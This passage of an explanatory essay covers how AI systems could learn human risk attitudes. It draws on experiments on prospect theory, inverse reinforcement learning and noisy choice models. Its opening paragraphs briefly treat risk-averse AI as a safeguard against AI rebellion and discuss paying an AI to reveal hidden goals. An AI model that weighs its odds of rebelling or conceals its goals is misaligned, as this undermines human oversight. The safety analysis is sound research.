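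Some critics see an advantage in bolder AIs, because a failed rebellion would warn the world. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse systems would wait to rebel until nobody could stop them. Thornley answers that developers could pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals, without risking a successful rebellion. A paid confession might persuade fewer people than a failed rebellion, but it would be much safer.

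### What misread feedback would do to the chosen attitude

Misread feedback does the most damage when developers apply their chosen risk attitude to a reward learned from people. Suppose a developer trains the car in the crash example to maximise its average reward over the worst 50% of trips. With the true crash loss of 50, the car should take the fast route at crash risks up to 4.2%. If the learner infers a loss of 490, the limit falls to 0.5%, because the inflated loss already includes the judge's caution and the designer adds more. Inferring too small a loss makes the car take too much risk. If the true loss is 74 and the learner infers 60, the limit rises from 3.0% to 3.6%.

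Training an AI to be cautious about resources avoids this problem at first, because the correct answers come from a formula. But developers may also train the same model on human feedback, which could change its risk attitude. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. Extra caution is not always safer, as the example of the stolen $10 showed.

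Feedback about gambles could instead make the AI bolder. Suppose raters follow CPT with the 1992 median parameters and compare sure amounts with a 5% chance of $100. They are indifferent at about $10, whereas an agent with the designer's target of ρ = 0.01 would be indifferent at $3.21. A Boltzmann learner infers from the raters' choices that $100 has 20 times the reward of $10. If it fits a power curve to these rewards, it will value an even chance of $100 at $59. The raters would value that coin flip at $37, close to the designer's target of $38. An AI trained on the learned reward would therefore take more risk on the coin flip than either the raters or the designer would.

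The raters' liking for long shots is a problem for this safeguard, because a rebellion with a small chance of success is a long shot with an enormous payoff. Developers could leave gambles over the AI's own resources out of the feedback, or repeat the risk-aversion training afterwards. They would still have to test for side effects in both directions. Dhoot and colleagues found that risk-aversion training made all four of their models favour immediate rewards more. They did not then train the models on further feedback, so their results don't show whether the caution would last if they had.

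## Whether risk attitudes are preferences or mistakes

An agent that acts for the judge in the crash example has to decide whether the judge's caution is a mistake it should correct for or a preference it should respect. The difference is large, since the highest acceptable crash risk was 8.3% if every departure from expected reward is a mistake and 1.0% if none is. Buchak's argument shows that caution can be rational, but only evidence can show whether the caution people display in experiments is rational in this way.

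Researchers have looked for this evidence in two ways. Some take the risk out of a lottery and check whether people still treat it the same way. Others show people that their choices conflict with a principle and let them change their minds.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the person received the total in all the boxes divided by 100. In this example, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25, and its mirror pays $22.50 for certain.

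Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, because nobody has a reason to do so.

The main experiment had 184 online participants, out of 673 across all versions. Each had a 20% chance of receiving the outcome of one of their choices. They valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors in random order, some starting with all the lotteries and others with all the mirrors. Ten of the lotteries paid or cost $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%. For the other two, which measured loss aversion, participants said how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $10 in one lottery and $15 in the other.

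People treated the mirrors much like the lotteries. In the lotteries, they overvalued small chances of a gain, undervalued large ones and did the opposite for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion was 80% as strong, even though the mirrors carried no risk of loss. If half the boxes hold $16 and the other half cost $10, the mirror pays the average of $3 for certain, so anyone who refuses it because of the negative boxes gives up $3.

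People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came purely from an attitude to risk, we would expect people to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Another 59% showed them at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The patterns were stronger in people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or did badly on a short reasoning test. Oprea concludes that valuing a list of possible payments takes effort, which people avoid by using rough shortcuts. Oprea doubts that people's valuations of lotteries reveal their real attitudes to risk, but doesn't deny that they have such attitudes.

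The result was weaker among 113 university students who had more training and five times the incentives. Their fourfold pattern was smaller in both versions, and the mirrors reproduced 82% of it but only 54% of their loss aversion. A real dislike of losses could explain much of the remainder, but so could a further mistake, since Oprea cites an experiment in which people made more errors when bidding on an object whose value was uncertain than on one whose value was fixed.

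### Whether the participants understood the task

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn reports that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuations of mirrors equalled exactly what the mirrors paid, and those of lotteries were as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn suspects that some of the participants who made errors mistook the mirrors for lotteries.

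Many participants also gave answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same prize. In Oprea's data, 21% did so, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did so.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants. They had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate fell sharply from question to question. Oprea also shows that among participants who made no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still follow the fourfold pattern and show loss aversion. About 75% of these participants' departures from the correct value are in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains strong.

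Both sides can be right about the numbers, because careless answers affect the mean and the median differently. Suppose three-quarters of people value every mirror correctly and the rest name a random amount between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's mean is $5 for a mirror that pays $2.50 and $20 for one that pays $22.50, while both medians are correct. Nine in ten of the random answers for the $2.50 mirror are too high, which is the direction prospect theory predicts. People who answer carelessly in one version will probably do so in the other, and this alone would produce a correlation.

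Oprea accepts much of this. *Reply to Data Colada* says the mirrors were meant to detect careless answers of this kind. Oprea and the critics disagree about how common such answers are in other experiments. The critics have a strong point here, because participants who contradict themselves about six times as often as usual are a poor guide to what earlier participants were doing. We therefore can't infer from the 97% figure how much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from mistakes.

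Oprea's study may be more relevant to feedback for AI systems, because its main participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for modest pay, and some of the people who rate AI behaviour work under similar conditions. These raters could take just as many shortcuts, even if carefully instructed students do not.

#### Simpler choices

A direct choice between two options avoids part of the problem. If people choose at random between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, they split evenly, so random choice can't be mistaken for a preference for long shots. Wu ran such an experiment in 2025. As Data Colada describes it, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Only about half took the 10% lottery, so the result is weaker evidence that people love long shots than that they treat lotteries and mirrors differently.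 Oprea cites an earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which direct choices between lotteries and between mirrors were nearly identical. The two results conflict, and differences in instructions may explain why.

#### What the dispute leaves standing

Peter Wakker, who helped develop the correction for distorted choices described earlier, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the conclusion many readers drew from it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational. They traced it to general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to, so finding the pattern in riskless tasks supports their account. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion but does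 not replace them.

The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". Economists usually call any observed choice a preference, but Oprea reserves the term for what is actually good for the person by their own standards. Wakker agrees that the pattern is not a preference in Oprea's sense. However, Oprea thinks welfare analysis should not accommodate the anomalies, while Wakker wants to use prospect theory to measure and remove them.

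A learner could use mirrors to separate risk attitudes from mistakes. Suppose a rater values a 10% chance of $25 at $6 and its mirror, which pays $2.50 for certain, at $5. The rater overvalues the mirror by $2.50 with no risk involved, so perhaps only $1 of the $3.50 excess on the lottery reflects an attitude to risk. Oprea reports that this kind of subtraction leaves very little of the prospect-theory pattern, even for the most sophisticated participants. Simonsohn finds that participants with no comprehension errors still show the pattern. The subtraction assumes that people make the same mistakes in both versions, which is doubtful for anyone who misunderstood only the mirror.

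### Showing people the principle they broke

When Allais presented his paradox to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, Savage also made the inconsistent choices. After reflection, he reversed one of them and described this as correcting an error. If most people did the same, a designer would have good reason to treat the pattern as a mistake.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people either Savage's or Allais's argument, whichever opposed the choices they had made, and let them choose again. The pair of choices inconsistent with expected utility theory remained the most common answer. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was very small, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that more recent experiments with real payoffs support the result.

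In one such experiment with 147 people, 60 at first broke the principle that a shared outcome should not affect the choice. After reading the argument for the principle, 32 of them (53%) changed their choices to comply. But an explanation can also create departures from expected utility. Of the 87 people who had complied at first, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for it. The overall share of violations barely changed, but Allais's pattern became much more common than its reverse, which it had not been at the start.

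#### Asking about the principle first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake as a violation of a principle of choice that the person would stop making once they understood the principle and what it implies. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six such principles and asked whether each should be used to make choices for them. About 85% said yes to any given principle. Only about 11% accepted reversed versions of the principles, so people were not just agreeing to everything.

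The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had endorsed a principle broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither.

Two of the principles bear most directly on risk attitudes. Independence requires a preference between two lotteries to survive when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Branch independence requires it to survive when an outcome that both lotteries share is replaced by another, and this is the one that Allais's choices break. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence on 500 people online:

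| Principle | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The totals favour Savage, since people who resolved a conflict usually kept the principle. The evidence is much weaker for independence, where the most common response was to leave the conflict alone. The last two rows weaken the evidence further, because online participants who had endorsed the nonsensical reversed rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as others did to fit the real one. Some of the revisions may therefore reflect a habit of following any rule one has agreed to.

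Online participants with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the independence principle, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept the principle once they think clearly about it.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. The experiment tested one of the simpler principles, which says that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They find that people see violations of this principle as mistakes, and also violations of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They find no such evidence for independence or branch independence. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more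 demanding principles even when someone points them out. If so, people who stick to a choice are not necessarily defending it.

#### Giving people a reason to refuse

Herweg and colleagues argue that the original design made the principles look too attractive, partly by placing them beside absurd ones. They dropped the absurd principles and showed lottery outcomes side by side, so that people could see a reason to break a principle. In one question, the first lottery pays €30 with probability 20%, €9 with probability 42% and otherwise nothing. The second is the same except that it pays €9 with probability 38%. The first has better odds, but one random number decides both, and there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting that outcome might knowingly choose the second.

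They ran the experiment with 237 people in Bonn and let everyone revise, whether or not they had endorsed the principle. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Only 40% of participants endorsed branch independence at the start, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

The 70% may be too high, because someone who rejects a principle at the outset, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator even if they just didn't want to go through their answers again. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

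Across these experiments, when people could revise their choices, between 31% and 55% of violations of independence or of the related principle in Allais's paradox disappeared. A designer who treats all violations alike would either overrule many people who stand by their choices or preserve many choices that people would take back.

### When there is no attitude to find

A third possibility is that an answer reflects neither a preference nor a consistent mistake. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may give a quite different answer months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this also happens when people rate the output of language models. They say developers should check whether people's ratings measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

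In two public datasets, some people rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of conversations with AI models, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they differed that much in 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

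Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange:

| Type of response | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|
| No real opinion | 57% |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 32% |
| Misread or confusing task | 9% |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% |

These shares, including the 57%, are of inconsistent ratings, not of all feedback. The researchers also used the content being rated to tell the types apart. For example, they took conflicting scores for a greeting as a sign that raters had no opinion, because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

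Inconsistent raters can also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters might discard lenient views along with careless answers. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

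Neither dataset includes choices between lotteries, but the problem applies to risk attitudes too. If on Monday a user accepts a 1% chance of losing files, and on Tuesday refuses the same chance, an agent that fits a detailed risk attitude to either answer is fitting noise. It would do better to ask again, or to act cautiously until the user has formed a view.

### Testing a particular attitude

These experiments suggest how a designer could classify risk attitudes as preferences or mistakes one at a time. The designer would first repeat the question to check that the person's answer is stable, and then test whether it stays the same after reframing, explanation and experience.

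A judge might hesitate to choose a fast route worth 10 over a slow route worth 5 because the fast route has a 1% chance of losing 50 instead. The designer can then offer the fast route's mirror, which gives for certain the results of 99 safe trips and one crash, added together and divided by 100. The mirror is worth 9.4 and carries no risk, so a judge who still hesitates is misjudging the sum. The designer can also describe the same final results as gains in one question and losses in another, since a change of wording alone should not alter what the judge wants.

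The explanation should include the best case for each choice, because people in the experiments moved towards whichever argument they read. Whoever gives the explanation should also check that the judge has understood it. If the judge keeps the original choice without understanding the argument against it, that does not show a considered preference, and a judge who changes it may only be obeying a rule.

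Giving the judge experience needs the most care. Oprea cites studies in which probability weighting, the Allais paradox and caution about small stakes shrink or disappear with practice, but a short record may contain no crash and make the judge bold for the wrong reason. The designer should therefore show a long record, such as 1,000 trips, which would include about ten crashes, and make clear that the judge is deciding about only one trip.

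The published evidence suggests roughly what such a test would find. Probability weighting looks most like a mistake, since it appears strongly in mirrors and often fades with experience, although Wu's results count against correcting it fully. Loss aversion is less clearly a mistake, because only about half of it appeared in mirrors among well-paid students. If a designer corrected the weighting and kept the rest, the agent would take the fast route at crash risks up to 4.4%.

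That figure describes one hypothetical judge, and the lowest probability in Oprea's experiment was 10%, far above the risk of most accidents. The test therefore has to use the kind of risk the agent will face. If a judge understands that the fast route is better on average and has seen how often it ends in a crash, but still refuses it, the agent has good reason to take the slow route.

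## Whether values, risk attitudes and noise can be told apart

A judge who undervalues the mirror of the fast route is making a mistake only if the judge wants more reward rather than less. Nobody would seriously dispute that the judge wants more, but a learner could not discover this by watching the judge. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner needs assumptions of this kind, however much behaviour it sees.

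### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and attitudes to risk. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that any remaining difficulty can't be due to a lack of data.

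Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

Suppose someone always chooses between money lotteries by the average square root of the dollars, and so takes a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130. Here are four explanations, with the choices of an agent that adopts each reward and maximises its average:

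| Reward | How the person decides | Agent: $100 or the ticket? | Agent: $100 or $130, both certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of dollars | Maximises the average reward | $100 | $130 |
| Dollars | Maximises the average square root of the reward | Ticket | $130 |
| Minus the square root of dollars | Minimises the average reward | Ticket | $100 |
| Always zero | Follows a habit that ignores reward | Either | Either |

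All four fit every choice this person will ever make between money lotteries, but they lead to different agents. The error can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent does, there is at least one reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation. Adding a line or two to a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour makes it produce the behaviour itself, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The habit explanation is close to this minimum because it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero. The reversed explanation in the third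 row needs only two more minus signs than the one in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the habit explanation, so a preference for simplicity does not select it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and claim only that their result holds for reasonable languages, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

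Watching the person in more environments does not help either. It can resolve some of the older ambiguities in IRL, but here the learner has already been given everything the person would do. The learner needs a normative assumption, an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The assumption that people want more money rather than less rules out the last two rows of the table, but it does not distinguish the first two, which differ in whether the person's caution belongs to their values or to their attitude to risk.

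### Separating the task from the attitude

Lazzati and Metelli make an assumption that can separate those two rows. In their model, a person earns a reward at each step of a task, the rewards add up, and a utility function U applies to the total. The person maximises the average of

U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and H is the number of steps. The rewards describe the task and U describes the attitude to risk. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which U is a straight line.

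Because U applies to the total, a person's choice can depend on what they have already earned. This explains why the person who takes a sure €50 when they have nothing may gamble on €150 when they have €1,000, a pattern that looks random to a standard learner. Suppose the gamble succeeds half the time and U is the square root. With nothing earned, the sure €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. With €1,000 already earned, the figures are 32.40 and 32.77, so the same person now gambles. An exponential utility would not produce the switch, because the caution it implies does not depend on wealth. Lazzati and Metelli also construct a four-step task in which a person who ignored past earnings would lose an eighth of the whole range of utility.

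If nothing in the task is left to chance, cautious and reckless people behave alike, because a higher total reward has a higher utility under every increasing U. A robot that watches someone work in a perfectly predictable kitchen can therefore learn what they are trying to do, but not what risks they would take.

Choices without risk can still help, because they reveal the rewards without any influence from U. For example, the person in the table could be offered either $100 on each of two days or $300 on one day and nothing on the other. If the reward is the square root of each day's dollars, the two payments are worth 20 and the single payment 17.3. If the reward is dollars, they are worth 200 and 300. The two explanations therefore predict different choices here, even though they predict the same choice in every one-off gamble. The test works only if rewards add up from day to day, which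 is another assumption.

#### What one task leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli assume the rewards are known and ask how much behaviour then reveals about U. One choice reveals little. If U(0) is zero, someone who takes the sure $100 over the 80% ticket shows only that U(130) is less than 1.25 times U(100). That rules out a straight line, but it allows both the square root and a much flatter curve, such as dollars to the power 0.3. If the ticket's chance of winning rises to 90%, someone with the square-root curve would take the ticket, while someone with the flatter curve would still take the $100.

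They prove the general result that two utilities can fit all of a person's behaviour in one task and yet make entirely different behaviour optimal once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original task, a plan that is nearly perfect under one utility can be poor under the other. An agent that picked either utility could therefore fail at predicting the person, imitating them and judging plans on their behalf.

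Observing the person in more environments solves this problem, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's. If the learner sees the person's best plans for every possible set of odds and rewards, only one utility function fits. For example, as the ticket's chance of winning rises, the person eventually switches from the $100 to the ticket, and the chance at which they switch equals U(100)/U(130). If U is the square root, that chance is 87.7%. Repeating this with other prizes gives the rest of the utility curve.

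#### The experiment

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with four levels and five moves. At each move, a player could stay and collect the level's payment, which ranged from nothing at the bottom to €500 at the top. They could instead take double the payment, with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The participants answered for about 30 combinations of level, move and money earned so far.

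Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the money already earned, which standard IRL models do not allow. But the answers were hypothetical, and one careless answer among 30 could create such a dependence.

They then compared utility curves by how far each participant's plan fell short of the best plan under that curve. The average shortfall was 13% for the square root, 28% for a straight line and 45% for the square. That ranking partly reflects the measure, because the square root would tend to score best even if nobody were cautious. For example, a participant who earns half the best possible total falls short by 29% under the square root, 50% under the straight line and 75% under the square.

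The more informative comparison used a separate curve for each participant, based on what chance of €5,000 they had said would be as good as each of eight sure amounts. These personal curves had an average shortfall of 22%, only a little better than the straight line. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot carry an attitude over from single gambles to a sequence of decisions. If so, a risk attitude that an agent measures with a short questionnaire may predict little about how its user wants a long task done. For two participants, all four curves gave a shortfall of at most 1%, so their choices in the game could not be used to tell whether they were cautious or bold.

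Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem, learning rewards and utility together, for future work. Their model also assumes that people always carry out the best plan, so it has no noise.

### When more caution predicts more gambling

The obvious way to add noise is to put expected utility into the Boltzmann formula, as many economists do when they estimate risk attitudes. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that in the resulting model, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to gamble than a less risk-averse one.

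They use a common family of curves with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

with the logarithm taking over at θ = 1. A person with θ = 0 is risk-neutral, θ = 0.5 gives the square root, and larger values mean more caution. Multiplying all the stakes by the same number does not change which option the person prefers.

In one of their examples, people choose between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. Anyone with θ above 0.19 prefers the $5, so the share choosing the gamble should keep falling as θ rises. With β = 1, it falls from 87% at θ = 0 to 22% at θ = 0.75, but then rises to 33% at θ = 2 and 44% at θ = 5.

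A larger θ flattens the utility curve, which brings the utilities of $5 and $60 closer together. Eventually the difference in utility between the two options shrinks too, while the noise stays the same size. A very cautious person strongly prefers the $5, but because the difference in utility is small, the formula predicts something close to a coin flip.

This causes two problems for a learner. If someone gambles 25% of the time, their θ could be 0.5 or about 1.15, and the learner cannot tell which from the data. If someone never gambles, the learner estimates their θ at about 0.75, however cautious they are, because gambling is least likely at that value. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for every pair of gambles that differ in risk, the modelled probability of choosing the riskier one eventually rises with risk aversion. This holds for CRRA curves and for the exponential (CARA) curves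 that Forethought proposes for AI systems. Any noise that is independent of the option and equally spread for both has the same effect, even if it does not follow the Boltzmann formula.

#### Anne and Bob

A natural response is to let each person have their own noise level, as Ghosal and colleagues do when they fit β. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that this does not remove the problem. In their example, Anne has a θ of 0.8 and Bob has a θ of 0.3. Anne is also the less noisy of the two, with an error variance of 0.5 against Bob's 1. The errors follow a normal distribution, which behaves much like the Boltzmann formula. The table gives the predicted chance that each takes the sure amount instead of a 50–50 gamble with the same average:

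| Sure amount | Gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

At the original stakes, Anne is more likely to play safe in every row. When the stakes triple, Bob is.

With CRRA curves, multiplying the stakes by k multiplies every gap in utility by k^(1 − θ). Tripling the stakes therefore multiplies Anne's gaps by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. As the stakes rise, Bob's choices become more consistent much faster than Anne's. Both prefer the sure amount, so he starts to choose it more often than she does. In the first row, doubling the stakes is enough to reverse the order.

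An analyst who saw only the larger stakes would see Bob play safe more often, yet estimate that he was the less risk-averse of the two. If real people do not reverse in this way, a learner that fitted both people correctly at small stakes would wrongly predict that the more risk-averse one takes more risks at large stakes. Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment by David Bruner that counts against the reversal. In it, more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two options with the same average payoff.

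#### The condition on curvature

The second derivative u″(x) measures how sharply a utility curve bends at x. For a small gamble around x, the utility a person gives up by gambling is about half the variance of the gamble multiplied by −u″(x). If Anne is the more risk-averse, Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. For the curves in the example, it is 0.375 × √x, which is 1.2 at $10 and 12 at $1,000. Bob's gaps in utility keep growing relative to Anne's, so there is always some gamble for which they outweigh any difference in noise. For CARA curves, the ratio grows exponentially. The theorem also covers noise that varies from question to question, as long as similar questions have similar noise.

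The ratio can grow without limit only if the stakes can too. If no payoff exceeds $66, the largest in the table, the ratio stays below about 3.05. Anne would then play safe at least as often as Bob in every such choice if the standard deviation of his errors were at least that many times hers. In the example, it is only 1.4 times hers. A designer who keeps the stakes within a known range can check whether the fitted noise levels cause reversals there, but the check doesn't cover larger stakes.

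Some families of curves avoid the problem. One consists of weighted averages of the same two curves, with a different weight for each person. Suppose Bob has the curve with θ = 0.3 and Anne has an equal mixture of that curve and the one with θ = 0.8. If her errors are half as large as his, dividing her utility gap by her noise gives Bob's result plus a further amount from the more cautious curve, so she chooses the safer option more often at any stakes. Sung and Wincelberg recommend mixtures of two CRRA curves or of two CARA curves. Another family has absolute risk aversion of 1/(a + bx), where b is the same for everyone and only a varies. These families make reversals avoidable even when people choose among more than two options, but a cautious person who is noisy enough will still gamble more than a bold one.

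### Where the noise belongs

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the standard model but think the critics demand too much, because a more risk-averse person does not always have a stronger preference for the safer option. For example, two gambles might have the same chance of paying the worst result, $4. Otherwise, the safer gamble pays $10 and the riskier one pays $9 or $12 with equal probability. A moderately cautious person clearly prefers the safer gamble. An extremely cautious person focuses almost entirely on the $4, which is equally likely in both, and hardly cares which gamble they get. Near-random choices by that person would not mean that the model has failed.

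They measure the strength of a preference as the amount of money that must be added to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. In their view, a more risk-averse person should choose the safer option more often only when this amount grows with risk aversion. It always grows when one option is a sure payoff. The choices in the Anne and Bob table each include a sure payoff, so the reversal there is a failure even by this weaker standard.

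Their remedy is to add the noise to these amounts of money instead of to utility. When one option is certain, this means comparing it with the gamble's cash value, the sure amount the person finds equally good. Tripling the stakes triples the difference between the sure amount and the cash value for both Anne and Bob, so their order in the table could not change. Sung and Wincelberg prove that noise in cash values still produces reversals for some gambles. But if everyone is equally noisy, these reversals occur only when both options are uncertain, and with CARA curves only where Keffert and Schweizer would not expect caution to strengthen the preference. With CRRA curves, noise in cash values causes serious errors even for some gambles that experimenters commonly use.

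Apesteguia and Ballester treat noise as variation in the risk attitude itself. In a random-parameter model, a person's risk attitude θ varies around a typical value from one choice to the next, and the person then picks the better option without error. The person gambles when θ falls below the level at which the two options are equally good, so a higher typical θ always makes gambling less likely.

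The table compares the predicted share of gamblers for the choice between $5 and the 10% chance of $60. The noise in utility and in cash value has β = 1, and the noise in attitude is a logistic error with a scale of 0.5:

| Typical θ | Noise in utility | Noise in cash value | Noise in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 4% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 2.0% | 3% |
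| 5 | 44% | 1.8% | Under 0.1% |

The choice of model also affects estimates from real data. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment with 253 people and obtained an average θ of 0.66 when the model placed the noise in utility and 0.75 when it placed the noise in attitude. For the most risk-averse participants, the figures were 1.46 and 1.87. A learner that put the noise in the wrong place would therefore make its largest errors in estimating θ for the most cautious users.

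Random-parameter models have weaknesses too. If θ is never negative, they predict that nobody will choose a gamble over receiving its average payoff for certain, but people regularly do. If θ can be negative, they predict that the same share of people will gamble whether the stakes are a few cents or a month's pay. Researchers usually add a small chance of a random slip, which brings back a second kind of noise. Sung and Wincelberg also found cases with three options where these models predict that the more risk-averse person will make riskier choices overall.

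A designer who keeps the standard model should at least fit the noise separately for each user. When Keffert and Schweizer gave everyone the same noise level, the estimates of θ fell in a narrow range. When they fitted each person's noise level separately, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models. This agreement makes the estimates more trustworthy at the stakes in the data, but Sung and Wincelberg's result still applies to predictions at other stakes.

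Keffert and Schweizer note that many of these difficulties also arise when prospect theory replaces expected utility. This is relevant to the noisy version of CPT that Kwon and colleagues used.

### Questions that separate the explanations

Changing the stakes can show where the noise in someone's choices comes from. Suppose a person like Anne chooses a sure $8 over a 50–50 gamble on $4 or $12 in 60% of cases, and all the payoffs are then multiplied by 100. If the noise is in utility, she should choose the sure payment in 73% of cases. If the noise is in cash values, that share should rise to almost 100%, and if the noise is in her risk attitude, the share should stay at 60%. Tripling the stakes would be much less useful, because noise in utility would then raise the share only to 62%, and distinguishing that from 60% would take thousands of answers.

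Varying the odds is just as important, since the crash example showed that questions with a single probability can leave a large error undetected. But varying both the odds and the stakes is not enough if every lottery has only one prize. Compare someone who values money by its square root and treats probabilities correctly with someone who values each dollar equally and squares the chance of winning, as in Buchak's theory. Both value a chance p of winning x dollars at p² × x, so no lottery of this form can tell them apart. A lottery with two prizes can distinguish them, since the first person would value an even chance of $100 or $25 at $56.25 and the second would value it at $43.75.

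This is the most important difference between a value and a risk attitude for the learner to detect, and simple questions about gambles that yield either a prize or nothing won't reveal it.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) automates the choice of questions. Its method identifies a distortion riskmetric, a rule that scores an uncertain loss by reweighting its outcomes by rank. Distortion riskmetrics include CVaR, as well as measures of spread that are not coherent risk measures, such as the difference between a high and a low percentile.

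The method starts with a list of candidate rules and gives each the same probability. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the two most probable candidates and find the pair of portfolios on which they disagree most clearly. (Once in a hundred rounds, pick two candidates at random instead.)
2. Ask the person to choose between the two portfolios.
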